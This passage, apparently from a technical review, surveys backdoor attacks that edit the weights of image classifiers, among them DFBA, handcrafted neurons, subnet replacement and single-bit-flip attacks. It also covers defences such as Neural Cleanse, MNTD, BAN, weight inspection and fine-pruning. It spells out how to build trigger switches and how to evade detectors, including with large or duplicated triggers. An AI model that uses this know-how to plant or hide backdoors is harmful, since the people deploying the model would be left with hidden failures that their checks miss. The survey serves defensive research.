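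If the chosen input has a weight of 1, the average sums for clean and triggered images are 1 apart. Their standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41, which gives a separation of about 0.77. If the attacker raises that weight to 3, the averages are 3 apart and the standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, which gives a separation of about 0.997. Tripling all the weights would leave the separation at 0.77, because the standard deviation would triple too.

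Hong and colleagues continue until the separation exceeds 0.99. If a neuron responds more strongly to clean images than to triggered ones, they first flip the signs of the weights. If strengthening the chosen inputs isn't enough, they also weaken the others.

Next, the attacker can lower the neuron's bias so that clean images mostly produce zero. If μ is the average clean sum and σ its standard deviation, the new bias is

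b = −μ − kσ

with k between about 1 and 3. In the example, suppose the clean sums average 1 and the triggered sums average 4. With σ = 0.5 and k = 2, the bias is −2, so a typical triggered image gives an output of 2 and a typical clean image gives zero. If the sums really follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean images will still get through. With k = 1 the figure would be 16%, and with k = 3 about 0.1%.

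DFBA's switch is much stricter and almost never turns on for a clean image. Hong and colleagues can tolerate more leakage because many neurons share the signal, so a stray output from one matters less. They lower the bias to protect the backdoor from further training, which can't adjust a weight through a neuron that outputs zero. An attacker who doesn't expect further training can skip this step. Finally, the attacker strengthens the weights from the chosen neurons to the target class.

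In a convolutional layer, the attacker can simply copy the trigger's pattern into a filter, because a filter responds strongly where the image resembles its weights. Hong and colleagues replace one to three filters in the first layer this way. They then run clean and triggered samples through the edited layer and use the average difference between the outputs as the pattern for filters in the next layer.

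In deeper networks, they leave the convolutional layers unchanged. They adjust the trigger until it changes the input to a later layer as much as possible, then edit only the layers after that point. Like DFBA, this version fits the trigger to the network, but it needs gradients and samples to do so.

The attacker can also set more complicated conditions, because a single neuron can work as a logical AND. If a neuron has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a weight of 1 on each input and a bias of −1, it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. A neuron with a negative weight can work as a NOT, so a backdoor could require one pattern to be present and another to be absent.

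Hong and colleagues used 50 to 250 sample images per attack. On CIFAR-10, 50 were enough for an ASR of 100%, whereas poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. The editing took a few minutes on simple networks and an hour on the most complex one. In the worst cases, accuracy fell from 97% to 94% on handwritten digits and from 89% to 86% on photographs of house numbers.

Cao and colleagues compared the handcrafted method with DFBA on handwritten digits and reported ASRs of 94.59% and 100%, respectively. But Hong and colleagues reached 100% with the handcrafted method on their own digit network, using either of the two patterns they tried. The attacker must choose many settings for this method, so the gap may come from how each group set it up. The comparison suggests that DFBA is easier to set up well, but it is weaker evidence that DFBA is more powerful.

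### A narrow strip trained separately

To test neurons one by one, an attacker needs the victim's weights and a way to run the network. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that needs neither. The attacker knows only the network's design and has a small set of unlabelled images similar to those the network will process.

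The attacker builds a separate network that has the same layers as the victim's but is extremely narrow, usually with one channel in each layer. It has a single output, s, and the attacker trains it to output zero on clean images and a large number, a, on triggered ones. Training minimises

s(x)² + c · (s(x′) − a)²

where x is a clean image, x′ is the same image with the trigger, and c sets the balance between the two aims. The attacker then overwrites one channel per layer of the victim's network with this strip, and sets every weight between the strip and the rest of the network to zero. The strip's output feeds into the target class with a weight of 1.

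Qi and colleagues illustrate this with a picture that scores 8 for "car" and 2 for "bird". If a = 20 and the target class is "bird", the trigger raises the score for "bird" to 22. The score for "car" stays at 8, whereas DFBA would have lowered it.

This is an earlier form of DFBA's isolated chain. The main difference is that DFBA computes the switch directly, while Qi and colleagues train theirs. Training takes longer and needs images, but it can make the backdoor tolerate an imperfect trigger. They randomly moved, rotated, resized and brightened the trigger during training, then photographed real objects with the trigger beside or on them. The network gave the target class for all twelve photographs they show, with 100% confidence in eleven. They chose these photographs as typical examples, so the results aren't a measured success rate. But there is no similar evidence for DFBA's switch,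 which can fail if pixel values are slightly off.

Since the attacker doesn't look at the victim's weights, the choice of channels is effectively random. Qi and colleagues therefore repeated each test ten times. On CIFAR-10, they attacked ten separately trained copies of each design. On ImageNet, they attacked one published model of each design and varied the channels. The table gives their median results.

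| Dataset | Network | ASR | Accuracy loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 99.91% | 13.56 |

The backdoor worked in every design, but the damage depended heavily on how many spare channels the network had. MobileNet-V2 is a compact network with depthwise convolutions, which the DFBA tests did not cover. An isolated chain can evidently work there, but almost any user would notice the damage.

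The repeated runs also help show how much the random choice of neurons matters, which the DFBA results leave open. Qi and colleagues found that the accuracy loss hardly varied between runs on VGG16 and Wide-ResNet-40, but varied more on the narrower ResNets. Cao and colleagues give only one figure for a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, a loss of 2.68 points, so their choice of neurons could have been lucky or unlucky. That loss is less than half the median in the table, although both attacks should affect clean images in much the same way, by removing one channel from each layer.

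Qi and colleagues estimate that the strip takes up less than 0.05% of a VGG16's capacity. That figure covers only the strip, so it understates the number of weights that change. Between two fully connected layers of 512 neurons each, a strip one neuron wide needs a single weight, but isolating it requires setting 1,022 other weights to zero. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their method changes more weights than attacks that use gradients.

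### Neurons that the network needs

An attacker can easily put a backdoor in an expendable neuron, but a defender can remove that neuron just as easily. *A General Approach to Enhance the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks by Decision Path Coupling* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore ties the backdoor to neurons that matter for the target class.

Zhao and colleagues look for these neurons in the last convolutional layer of a clean network. They first select neurons that produce a similar pattern of outputs for different images of the target class. They measure similarity by the cosine between two lists of outputs, which ignores overall strength, so (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0) have a similarity of 1. A neuron's average similarity within the target class must exceed 0.9. They then discard neurons whose average across images of all classes is more than 0.7, because these respond in much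 the same way to everything. From the rest, they take the ten that also matter to the largest number of other classes.

They then train a network on poisoned data, with an extra term in the training error. The term is small when triggered images produce the same pattern in those ten neurons as ordinary images of the target class do in the clean network. If the training succeeds, a defender who removes the neurons that carry the backdoor also damages the network's ability to recognise ordinary images.

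Zhao and colleagues added this step to eight existing attacks and tried eight defences against them. The average ASR before any defence rose by 2.45 points, and clean accuracy fell by 0.30. Their measure of how well an attack survives a defence rose from 39.10% to 62.45%. That measure also depends on how much accuracy the defence removes, because they assume that a user will reject a repaired model that has lost more than ten points and go back to the one with the backdoor.

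The ten neurons guide the training, but it can change any weight in the network, so this is not a sparse edit. Getting the same effect by overwriting neurons, as DFBA does, would be hard because a neuron loses its old function once the attacker replaces its weights. A direct edit would have to add a response to the trigger while keeping the neuron's response to ordinary images. Choudhary and colleagues avoid choosing between useful and useless neurons by drawing a sparse direction at random.

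### How few changes are enough?

The smallest edits are mostly to weights in the last layer, where each weight connects one neuron directly to the score of one class. A change there affects the score without passing through later neurons.

Rakin and colleagues introduced the targeted bit trojan (TBT) in 2020. According to *Aegis* (2023), a paper on defences against such attacks, the attacker finds the neurons feeding the last layer that most influence the target class, and computes a trigger that activates them strongly. An optimisation then chooses which bits (the 0s and 1s that encode a number) to flip in these neurons' weights. The attack needs on the order of 100 flips. It was designed for quantised models, which store each weight as a small whole number to save memory.

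Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, count parameters instead of bits. Their method gives each possible change an on/off gate. If w is the original weight, d the proposed change and g the gate, the new weight is

w′ = w + g · d

where g is 0 or 1. Training adjusts the changes and the gates together, and adds a penalty for every gate that is open. A change stays only if it contributes more to the backdoor than its penalty costs. Warnecke and colleagues assume no knowledge of the training data.

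For a traffic-sign classifier, this left 30 changed parameters, or 0.069% of the total. A trigger covering 6.25% of the image made the model classify stop signs as right-of-way signs. The percentage of changed parameters is higher than in some other attacks only because the model was small, with about 43,500 parameters. In a model with 25 million, 30 parameters would be about 0.0001%.

Rounding limits how small each change can be. If a quantised model stores weights in steps of 0.01, a change from 0.300 to 0.304 disappears. Warnecke and colleagues therefore had to balance the number of changes against their size. Rounding could also erase the tiny changes made by Garg and colleagues, who had suggested that rounding errors might help to hide them.

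Warnecke and colleagues needed so few changes because they placed them in tampered hardware, which swaps in the altered parameters as the model runs. The model file stays the same, so a checksum doesn't detect the backdoor.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the edit to a single bit. Their attack, OneFlip, works on models that store weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers. This format records a sign, a power of two and a fraction:

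value = ± 2ᵉ · (1 + f)

For example, 0.75 is 2⁻¹ × 1.5. Flipping one bit can change it to −0.75, 0.875, 1.5 or about 2.5 × 10³⁸. The last value would stop the network from working, while 0.875 is too close to the original to be much use.

Nearly all weights in a trained network lie between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore search the last layer for a positive weight that flipping one bit can raise to between 1 and 2, so that it exceeds the others. Weights of 0.75 and 0.08 qualify because one flip can change them to 1.5 and 1.28, but no single flip brings 0.2 into that range. They then test each candidate on 1,024 clean images and drop any whose flip lowers accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

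Only after choosing the weight do they compute a trigger, using gradients to find a faint pattern that strongly activates the neuron behind it. That neuron feeds into every class, so the trigger raises other scores too. If its output is A, the target class overtakes another class when

A · (w_target − w_other) > the other class's original lead

Suppose the trigger raises A to 10, the edited weight is 1.5, and the neuron's weight for the leading class is 0.3. The target class then gains 10 × 1.2 = 12 points on the leading class, enough to overcome a lead of 8. Without the flip, the weight would be 0.75 and the gain only 4.5. On a clean image where the neuron outputs 0.1, the flip adds just 0.075 to the target class's score, so accuracy hardly changes.

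Li and colleagues tested four networks, and averaged the results over all target classes and five runs:

| Dataset | Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy loss in points | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

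CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ViT-B-16 is a transformer for images. The conference summary by Li and colleagues gives an average ASR of 99.6% and an average accuracy loss of 0.06 points.

These losses are far below those of the attacks that take over whole neurons. OneFlip leaves each neuron's incoming weights alone, so the network keeps all its features. But its trigger has to push an ordinary neuron far beyond its usual range, whereas DFBA's trigger only has to match a pattern that the edited switch responds to.

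Li and colleagues flip the bit by causing a hardware fault while the model is in memory. Flipping only one bit matters here because the attacker has to cause each change physically. Somebody who can edit the model file doesn't have to do this.

A single bit flip can also backdoor a quantised model. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) describes SOLEFLIP, an attack with an average attack success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0% across CIFAR-10, house numbers and ImageNet. An earlier attack, in *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, 2023), also needed about one flip on average, but its attacker had to help train the model first. Li and colleagues point out that this earlier attack made the model misclassify one particular input, so it was not a backdoor with a reusable trigger.

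In the simplest version of HAMLOCK, Amgain and colleagues edit one first-layer neuron, and tampered hardware carries out the rest of the attack. The weights contain no path from that neuron to the target class, so a defender who searches the model for a complete path won't find one.

### Results on the same dataset

All figures in the table below are for CIFAR-10, the only dataset with published figures for nearly all these attacks. The table leaves out the traffic-sign model of Warnecke and colleagues.

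The conditions differ even on one dataset. The ResNet-18 of Li and colleagues started at 87.45% accuracy, while most of the other networks started at 92% or 93%. Garg and colleagues fixed their trigger in advance, but DFBA, HAMLOCK, OneFlip and the handcrafted attack on a ResNet fitted theirs to the network. Hong and colleagues round accuracy to whole percentages, which could hide a loss of almost one point. The TBT figures come from Li and colleagues, who adapted the attack to 32-bit numbers. The adapted attack needed about twenty times as many flips as TBT needed in the quantised models it was made for, so the row is weak evidence of how TBT performs in its intended setting.

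| Method | What the attacker needs | What changes | Network | ASR | Accuracy loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation, Garg and colleagues | training data, gradients | potentially every weight, by at most 0.005 | ResNet-56 | 99.92% | 1.32 |
| Handcrafted, Hong and colleagues | 50–250 images, gradients for the trigger | 3–10% of neurons in each edited layer | ResNet-18 | 100% | less than 1 |
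| Subnet replacement, Qi and colleagues | the design, some unlabelled images, training of the strip | one channel per layer | VGG16 | 100% | 0.24 (median) |
| DFBA, Cao and colleagues | the weights | one neuron per layer | VGG16 | 100% | 0.55 |
| Decision path coupling, Zhao and colleagues | control of training | potentially every weight | VGG19 | 94.38% (average of eight attacks) | 3.00 |
| TBT, adapted by Li and colleagues | 1,024 images, gradients | about 2,051 bits in the last layer | ResNet-18 | 96.86% | 1.26 |
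| OneFlip, Li and colleagues | 1,024 images, gradients for the trigger | one bit of one weight | ResNet-18 | 99.96% | 0.01 |
| HAMLOCK, Amgain and colleagues | the weights, tampered hardware | one first-layer neuron | VGG16 | depends on the hardware | 0.2 |

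## Can the chain be found by running the model?

A defender who receives one of these models has its weights but not the trigger. The defender can run the model on any input and see the class scores. The defender can also use the weights to compute the gradient of a score with respect to the input, which shows how much brightening each pixel slightly on its own would change the score.

Many tests therefore try to reconstruct the trigger, a technique called trigger inversion. Xu and Koffas (2025) point out in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that the technique works on a finished model, so a defender can use it whether the attacker poisoned the training data or edited the weights.

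### Searching for an unusually small pattern

Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. They reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut. A few pixels are enough to move any image to the target class, while moving images to another class takes a much larger change. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, give the quantity that Neural Cleanse minimises for each class:

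error((1 − m)·x + m·δ, class) + β · |m|

Here x is a clean image, m is the mask and δ is the pattern. The error is small when the model assigns images with the pattern to the class under test. The second term is the size of the mask, and β sets how much that size counts. The program follows the gradient to find a small pattern that works, then repeats the search for the next class.

It then looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small. Suppose ten classes need patterns of 14, 52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 62, 63, 65 and 68 pixels. The median is 59, and the median distance from it is 4. Neural Cleanse calculates an anomaly index for each class:

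index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × median distance)

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. The pattern of 14 pixels has an index of 45 / 5.93 = 7.6, far above the usual limit of 2, so the program reports a backdoor with that class as its target. The pattern of 52 pixels has an index of 1.2, which is below the limit.

Searching separately for every class is slow. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put the time at more than eight days for a model with 250 classes, or about 46 minutes per class.

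The method also depends on the trigger being small and reliable, and Hong and colleagues exploited both conditions to evade it. They put handcrafted backdoors with checkerboard triggers into digit classifiers, the kind of model on which Neural Cleanse had originally done best, and ran Neural Cleanse five times on each. With triggers larger than 12×12 pixels, it detected at most 10% of the backdoors, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 98%. But a patch that large covers more than 18% of the image, so anyone looking at the image would see it.

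Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that moves at least 99% of images into a target class. If the real trigger works less often than that, the search has to add pixels, and the pattern no longer looks unusually small. When Hong and colleagues weakened a backdoor with an 8×8 trigger to an attack success rate (ASR) of 93%, the detection rate fell to zero. With a 4×4 trigger, they had to weaken the backdoor more to evade detection, and they report lowering the ASR by 46%.

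### Searching through internal features

A mask and a pattern describe a patch, but some attacks instead warp the whole image or reduce its number of colours. The later methods FeatureRE and UNICORN extend the search to these triggers.

FeatureRE uses the outputs of an inner layer, called features. It is based on the observation, as Xu and colleagues explain, that a flat boundary can often separate the features of triggered images from those of clean ones. Suppose clean images have features such as (0.2, 0.9, 0) and (0.3, 0.7, 0), and the trigger adds 5 to the third number. A boundary at 2.5 on the third number separates the two groups. FeatureRE searches for a change to the input that moves images' features across such a boundary. It scores the result mainly by how often the reconstructed trigger works, so the trigger doesn't have to be small.

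UNICORN adds a reversible transformation that converts the image into another form, in which the trigger may be simpler to describe. It searches for the trigger in that form and converts the result back into an image.

DFBA's features would be very easy to separate, because the last neuron in the path outputs zero on nearly all clean images and a large value on triggered ones. But FeatureRE and UNICORN still have to find an input that produces the large value, which they do by following gradients back to the image.

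### Judging a model by its answers

MNTD looks for backdoors without reconstructing a trigger. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the defender trains many clean and backdoored models and runs them all on the same inputs. With ten inputs and ten classes, each model produces 100 scores. The defender then trains a second classifier to predict from these scores whether a model has a backdoor, and adjusts the inputs to make clean and backdoored models easier to distinguish. To check a new model, the defender runs it on the adjusted inputs and passes its scores to the second classifier.

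Running the model without the trigger can reveal the chain only if the backdoor affects the model's answers to other inputs. Poisoning often has such side effects because training changes many weights at once, but DFBA's path outputs zero on almost every input without the trigger.

### Why a silent path escapes

Cao and colleagues prove two propositions about such tests, both assuming that no test input activates the backdoor path. Proposition 1 covers any test that, like MNTD, uses only the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The test gives the same result for the backdoored model as for the pruned classifier, which is the original network without the chosen neurons, because the two models give identical outputs on those inputs by Theorem 1.

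Proposition 2 makes the same claim for tests that use only the gradient of the outputs with respect to the input. The proof relies on ReLU, which has a slope of 1 above zero and a slope of 0 below it. Take the earlier switch with weights of 2 and −3 and a bias of −1.9, followed by one middle neuron and the output layer, each of which multiplies the signal by 10. The path adds 100 · s(x) to the target class's score, where s(x) is the switch's output. For the first pixel, the gradient along the path is

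100 × 2 = 200 when the switch is on, and 0 when it is off

The clean input (0.8, 0.3) gives the switch a sum of −1.2. Brightening the first pixel to 0.81 raises the sum to −1.18, but the output is still zero, so the gradient along this path is zero and can't be used to find the trigger, (1, 0). At (0.97, 0.01) the switch is already on, and the gradient along the path is 200 for the first pixel and −300 for the second. Following it brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which leads to the trigger.

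When the switch is silent, the middle neuron receives exactly zero from it, and ReLU's slope is undefined at zero. This doesn't affect the result, because the gradient along the path is a product of slopes and the switch's slope is zero. With GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the switch's slope is usually small but not zero, so Proposition 2 no longer holds exactly.

Neural Cleanse creates new inputs as it searches, so the condition has to hold at every step. Suppose it starts from the same random pattern on the backdoored model and the pruned classifier. If no image with that pattern turns on the path, both models give the same scores and gradients, so both searches move to the same next pattern. The searches stay identical until an image comes within a weighted distance λ of the trigger, where λ is the switch's output on an exact trigger.

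### Does this make the backdoor undetectable?

Cao and colleagues describe their backdoor as "provably undetectable" by various leading defences under mild assumptions. One assumption is that clean images don't activate the path, and their tests showed that this is mild. But they can't guarantee that inputs constructed by a defender won't activate it.

A defender who knows how DFBA works could try the possible triggers, because they contain only the highest and lowest pixel values. Only 2⁴ = 16 black-and-white patterns fit into the 2×2 patch that worked on handwritten digits, and in a convolutional network the position hardly matters. The defender could paste each pattern into a few dozen images and check whether one of them sends every image to the same class. A 4×4 greyscale patch has 65,536 possible patterns, which is still manageable, but a 4×4 colour patch has 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion,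 which is too many to try realistically.

A search can also start inside the network. Yu and colleagues describe FreeEagle, which feeds made-up values into the later layers, adjusts them to maximise each class's score, and looks for a class with an unusual result. Neither proposition covers this search, because it starts after the switch. In the example, raising the middle neuron's output by 1 raises the target class's score by 10 and lowers all the others by 10, so the gradient is steep.

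Yu and colleagues compared detectors on more than 5,000 backdoored models, including some made with DFBA. They report detection rates below 64.08% for existing methods that need no data and below 45.33% for those that do. These figures combine many kinds of attack, so they don't show how often FreeEagle catches DFBA in practice. Yu and colleagues were also promoting their own detector, which reads the weights of the last layer.

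BAN, a method from Xu and colleagues, avoids the silent path problem in another way. It multiplies the weights and biases by slightly different factors, chosen to make the model misclassify clean images. In a backdoored model, the errors tend to fall into the target class. The example switch normally turns on when its weighted sum exceeds 1.9. If BAN raised its weights by 30% and cut its bias by 30%, it would turn on for any clean image whose original sum was above about 1.02.

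But BAN uses gradients to choose the factors, and a silent switch has no gradient for its own weights either. BAN starts from random factors, which would have to turn the switch on by chance. Xu and colleagues tested BAN on backdoors created by training, so its performance against DFBA is uncertain.

Choudhary and colleagues describe the guarantees of DFBA and similar attacks as heuristic or tied to particular named defences. This slightly understates Proposition 1, which covers every test that uses only outputs on silent inputs, including tests not yet invented. But they are right that it falls well short of covering all efficient tests. A defender can also read the weights without running the model, and neither proposition applies to that.

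### What happened in the experiments

Cao and colleagues put DFBA backdoors into five digit classifiers and gave Neural Cleanse the whole training set, but it detected none of the backdoors. MNTD also detected none in five fully connected and five convolutional digit classifiers. Both methods missed the backdoors in five CIFAR-10 models as well.

These results agree with the propositions, but five models are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A test that caught 45% of such models would miss all five about one time in twenty. Cao and colleagues also give no false positive rate and don't report checking that their copy of MNTD could catch some other backdoor, so their result doesn't rule out a broken detector that never flags anything.

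For Neural Cleanse, they do give a figure for comparison, a 100% detection rate on handcrafted backdoors. They took it from a graph by Hong and colleagues, in which the detection rate depends on the trigger's size and the attack success rate. Hong and colleagues got the detection rate down to 10% or less with large triggers, so the 100% doesn't describe handcrafted backdoors in general.

Cao and colleagues also tested a version of DFBA in which clean images do turn on the path, but much more weakly than triggered ones. The propositions don't apply to this version, yet Neural Cleanse and MNTD again detected none of five models. In a third version, they replaced the zero weights with small random values. Neural Cleanse gave one such model an anomaly index of 1.138, well below the detection threshold of 2. So Neural Cleanse can't be failing only because clean images never turn on the path, and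 Cao and colleagues don't explain what else is responsible.

Hong and colleagues tested trigger inversion more directly by checking whether the reconstructed patterns worked. They used another group's method to reconstruct triggers from poisoned and handcrafted models, cut out the 4×4 patches, and pasted them into all the test images. The table shows the range of attack success rates for these patches across different original triggers.

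| Dataset | Network | Poisoned models | Handcrafted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | fully connected | 70–97% | 18–19% |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 44–91% | 13% |
| House numbers | convolutional | 44–47% | 20–23% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 14–18% | 15–16% |

A useless patch would score about 10%. In the fully connected networks, the method recovered working triggers from the poisoned models but not from the handcrafted ones. In the convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it failed on both, which makes that row weak evidence about the effect of handcrafting.

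The same group also made small changes to images to fool the models. The poisoned models tended to put the altered images into the target class, which could alert a defender. The handcrafted models did not, and they were harder to fool. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a handcrafted model classified 62% of the altered images correctly, compared with 15% for a poisoned model. A buyer could easily mistake the higher accuracy for a sign of a safer model.

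### Watching the model in use

Once the model is in use, the attacker has to send it the trigger and turn on the path to use the backdoor. The defender then has an input that activates the path, so the propositions no longer help the attacker.

The defender could log every neuron's highest output over 10,000 clean images, then raise an alarm whenever a later input drives a neuron above its recorded maximum. Every triggered image activates the chain, so an alarm on the right neuron would catch them all. The log would also give the defender a copy of the trigger.

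The defender doesn't know which neuron to watch. If new images come from the same source, the next one has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a given neuron's record. Across 5,000 neurons, that averages one false alarm for every two clean images. Watching only the neurons that stayed at zero would cut false alarms, but it would miss the version of DFBA that also responds to clean images. Requiring an output several times the old record might catch both versions, since the trigger produces a much larger output in each. Cao and colleagues counted activations to explain their attack and didn't test this kind of alarm.

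Defenders can also screen the inputs. Scale-up, one of the defences that Xu and Koffas examined, multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the label changes. Clean images often change label as they get brighter, while triggered ones tend to keep theirs. DFBA's trigger should be especially easy to catch this way, because its white pixels are already at the maximum and its black ones stay at zero, so the switch stays on. This follows from the construction, but Cao and colleagues didn't test it. Yu and colleagues warn that input screening often confuses triggered images with ones that the model is unsure about.

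Cao and colleagues tested PatchCleanser, which moves a cover across the image and compares the labels the model gives. When the cover hides the trigger, the label changes back, and this disagreement reveals the attack. On ImageNet, with a cover of about 22×22 pixels (1% of the image), PatchCleanser reduced the attack success rate of a small trigger to the level of random guessing.

With triggers of 31×31 pixels or more, the ASR was 100%. Covering even part of the pattern should turn off a strict switch, so the trigger's size alone doesn't fully explain this result. But the first filters of a standard ResNet cover only 7×7 pixels, so the switch can't depend on the whole patch. A large patch may contain several places that turn the switch on, some of which stay uncovered.

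A small trigger can get past PatchCleanser too. Cao and colleagues put two copies of a 4×4 trigger in different parts of the image, such as opposite corners. The cover could hide only one copy at a time, and the ASR was again 100%. A single backdoor path was enough because the switch works anywhere in the image.

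## Can the edited neurons be located in the weights?

A defender who still has the original model can find every edit by subtraction. Suppose the image in the two-pixel example has two more pixels outside the patch, and the neuron that became the switch originally had weights (2, −3, 0.7, −1.1) and a bias of 0.4. DFBA changes the weights to (2, −3, 0, 0) and the bias to −1.9. Subtracting the old values from the new ones gives (0, 0, −0.7, 1.1) and −2.3. The difference is zero for every other first-layer neuron, which identifies the switch. The difference also shows where the patch is, because DFBA keeps the switch's weights under the patch and sets the rest to zero.

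If the original weights are gone, the defender may still have their cryptographic hash, a secure kind of checksum. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not where or why. Saving the same weights in a different file format also changes the hash. Publishers could list a hash for each neuron, so that a mismatch would show which neuron changed.

Neither check finds an edit that isn't in the file. OneFlip changes a bit in memory, so the defender would have to compare the weights in memory with those in the file. Even that comparison could miss the attack described by Warnecke and colleagues, in which tampered hardware substitutes its own parameters during the calculation.

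### Further training and missing originals

If an honest owner has trained the model further, the difference is non-zero almost everywhere, and the defender has to look for neurons that changed unusually much. One simple measure is

relative change = length of (new weights − old weights) / length of old weights

where the length of a list of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. If further training moves each weight by about 0.02, a neuron with weights as large as the switch's has a relative change of about 0.01. The switch's own relative change is 0.34. A middle neuron whose weights went from (0.3, −0.5, 0.2) to (10, 0, 0) has a relative change of about 16.

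A DFBA path would therefore still stand out after light retraining, but the edits by Garg and colleagues would not, because they changed each weight by at most 0.005, which is less than the retraining changes weights in this example.

An attacker can also defeat simple subtraction by reordering neurons. If two neurons in a layer swap places, and the next layer's weights swap to match, the network computes the same function. But subtraction now compares unrelated neurons, so the defender has to match up the two networks' neurons first.

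A defender who doesn't know which model the attacker started from can't use another model of the same design for comparison. Two training runs from different random starting points produce different neurons, so differences between the two models aren't evidence of an edit.

### What a path leaves behind

Without the original model, the defender has to look for neurons that training would be unlikely to produce. DFBA's formulas should give the edited neurons several unusual features. The table shows these features in the two-pixel example, expanded to four pixels, three neurons per layer and three classes.

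| Where | Trace | Values in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch weights | zero for every pixel outside the patch | (2, −3, 0, 0) | follows from the construction; zero count tried only on a disguised version |
| Switch bias | almost cancels the positive weights | 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 | follows from the construction |
| Middle neuron | one non-zero input and no bias | (10, 0, 0), bias 0 | follows from the construction; zero count tried only on a disguised version |
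| Output layer | equal and opposite weights from one neuron | +10, −10, −10 | follows from the construction |
| Switch output | zero on nearly all clean images | 0 for (0.8, 0.3) | measured on clean images; removal test tried only on a disguised version |

Exact zeros should be easy to notice, because training almost never produces them. In a ResNet-18, a path through the 16 main convolutional layers after the first would add about 30,500 zeros to a network of 11 million weights. In the first layer, however, the edit can leave no zeros, because a three-by-three filter fits inside a patch of four by four pixels and the attacker has no weights outside the patch to set to zero.

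Cao and colleagues proposed two tests of this kind. One counts the zeros in the model, and the other removes first-layer neurons that output zero on every clean image. They report results only for a version of DFBA designed to evade both tests by using small random values in place of the zeros. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, this version kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and lost less than one point of accuracy. Its switch responded to clean images more strongly than many of the layer's 64 filters did. But the theorems about DFBA assume a silent path, so their guarantees don't apply to this version.

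A better measure than a zero count might still find the disguised neurons. For each neuron, the defender could calculate how much of its total weight is in one connection:

concentration = largest squared weight / sum of all squared weights

A middle neuron of a DFBA path has a concentration of exactly 1 before any attempt to disguise it, while an ordinary filter with 576 weights of similar size has a concentration of about 0.002. If the attacker replaces the neuron's 575 zeros with values of about 0.01 and leaves the connecting weight at 1.26, which is modest enough for a deep network, the concentration is still about 0.97. The measure would also work on many compressed models, where zeros are normal but a neuron with only one input is not.

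Another check uses the switch's bias. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a first-layer neuron's largest possible output is its bias plus the sum of its positive weights. For the switch, this is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, or 5% of the sum of its positive weights. An ordinary neuron with weights (0.5, −0.4, 0.3, 0.2) and a bias of −0.1 can reach 0.9, or 90% of that sum. A neuron that barely turns on even for the image that activates it most is suspicious, although training can also produce neurons that never turn on.

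A defender can inspect the output-layer weights attached to each neuron in the previous layer. With 1,000 classes, DFBA gives one of these neurons 999 identical negative weights and one positive weight of the same size. The 2026 detector by Yu and colleagues examines the output layer's weights, where this pattern would appear.

These traces are specific to DFBA and closely related backdoors, such as the isolated strip of Qi and colleagues. OneFlip instead leaves a single last-layer weight between 1 and 2, where nearly all the others are below 1. Hong and colleagues kept their new filter weights within each layer's existing range, so a search for unusually large values would not find them.

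### The signs of the weights reveal the trigger

Once the defender has found the switch, they can easily work out the trigger from the signs of its weights and the target class from the positive weight in the output layer. They can then find out whether the suspicion was right by pasting the trigger into some clean images and seeing whether the label changes.

In a convolutional network, the defender could build this pattern for every first-layer filter and test them all, so they may not need to find the switch first. A ResNet-18 has only 64 such filters, which means 64 patterns to try, far fewer than when guessing a colour patch without looking at the weights. If the layer skips some pixel positions, the defender has to paste each pattern at a few slightly different places, but the search is still small.

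Replacing zeros with random values would not prevent this, because the trigger still follows the signs of the switch's weights. An ordinary filter's pattern might affect some images, but it should rarely send all of them to one class. This test follows from how the backdoor is constructed, and Cao and colleagues don't report trying it. It would fail against attacks that don't change the first layer, including Choudhary and colleagues' attack.

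### Neurons that stay quiet on clean images

Other methods don't assume the backdoor was built in a particular way. They score every neuron, prune (remove) the most suspicious ones, and check whether the network still works.

The oldest of these methods is fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018. It assumes that the neurons carrying a backdoor do little on clean images. For N clean images x₁ to x_N, a neuron's score is its average output:

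score = (output on x₁ + … + output on x_N) / N

The defender removes the lowest-scoring neurons until accuracy drops noticeably, then trains the network further on clean data to recover accuracy.

If a layer's neurons have average outputs of 0, 0.02, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3, fine-pruning removes the neuron at 0 first. A DFBA neuron with an average output of 0 would always be among the first removed, and removing one neuron is enough to break the backdoor path.

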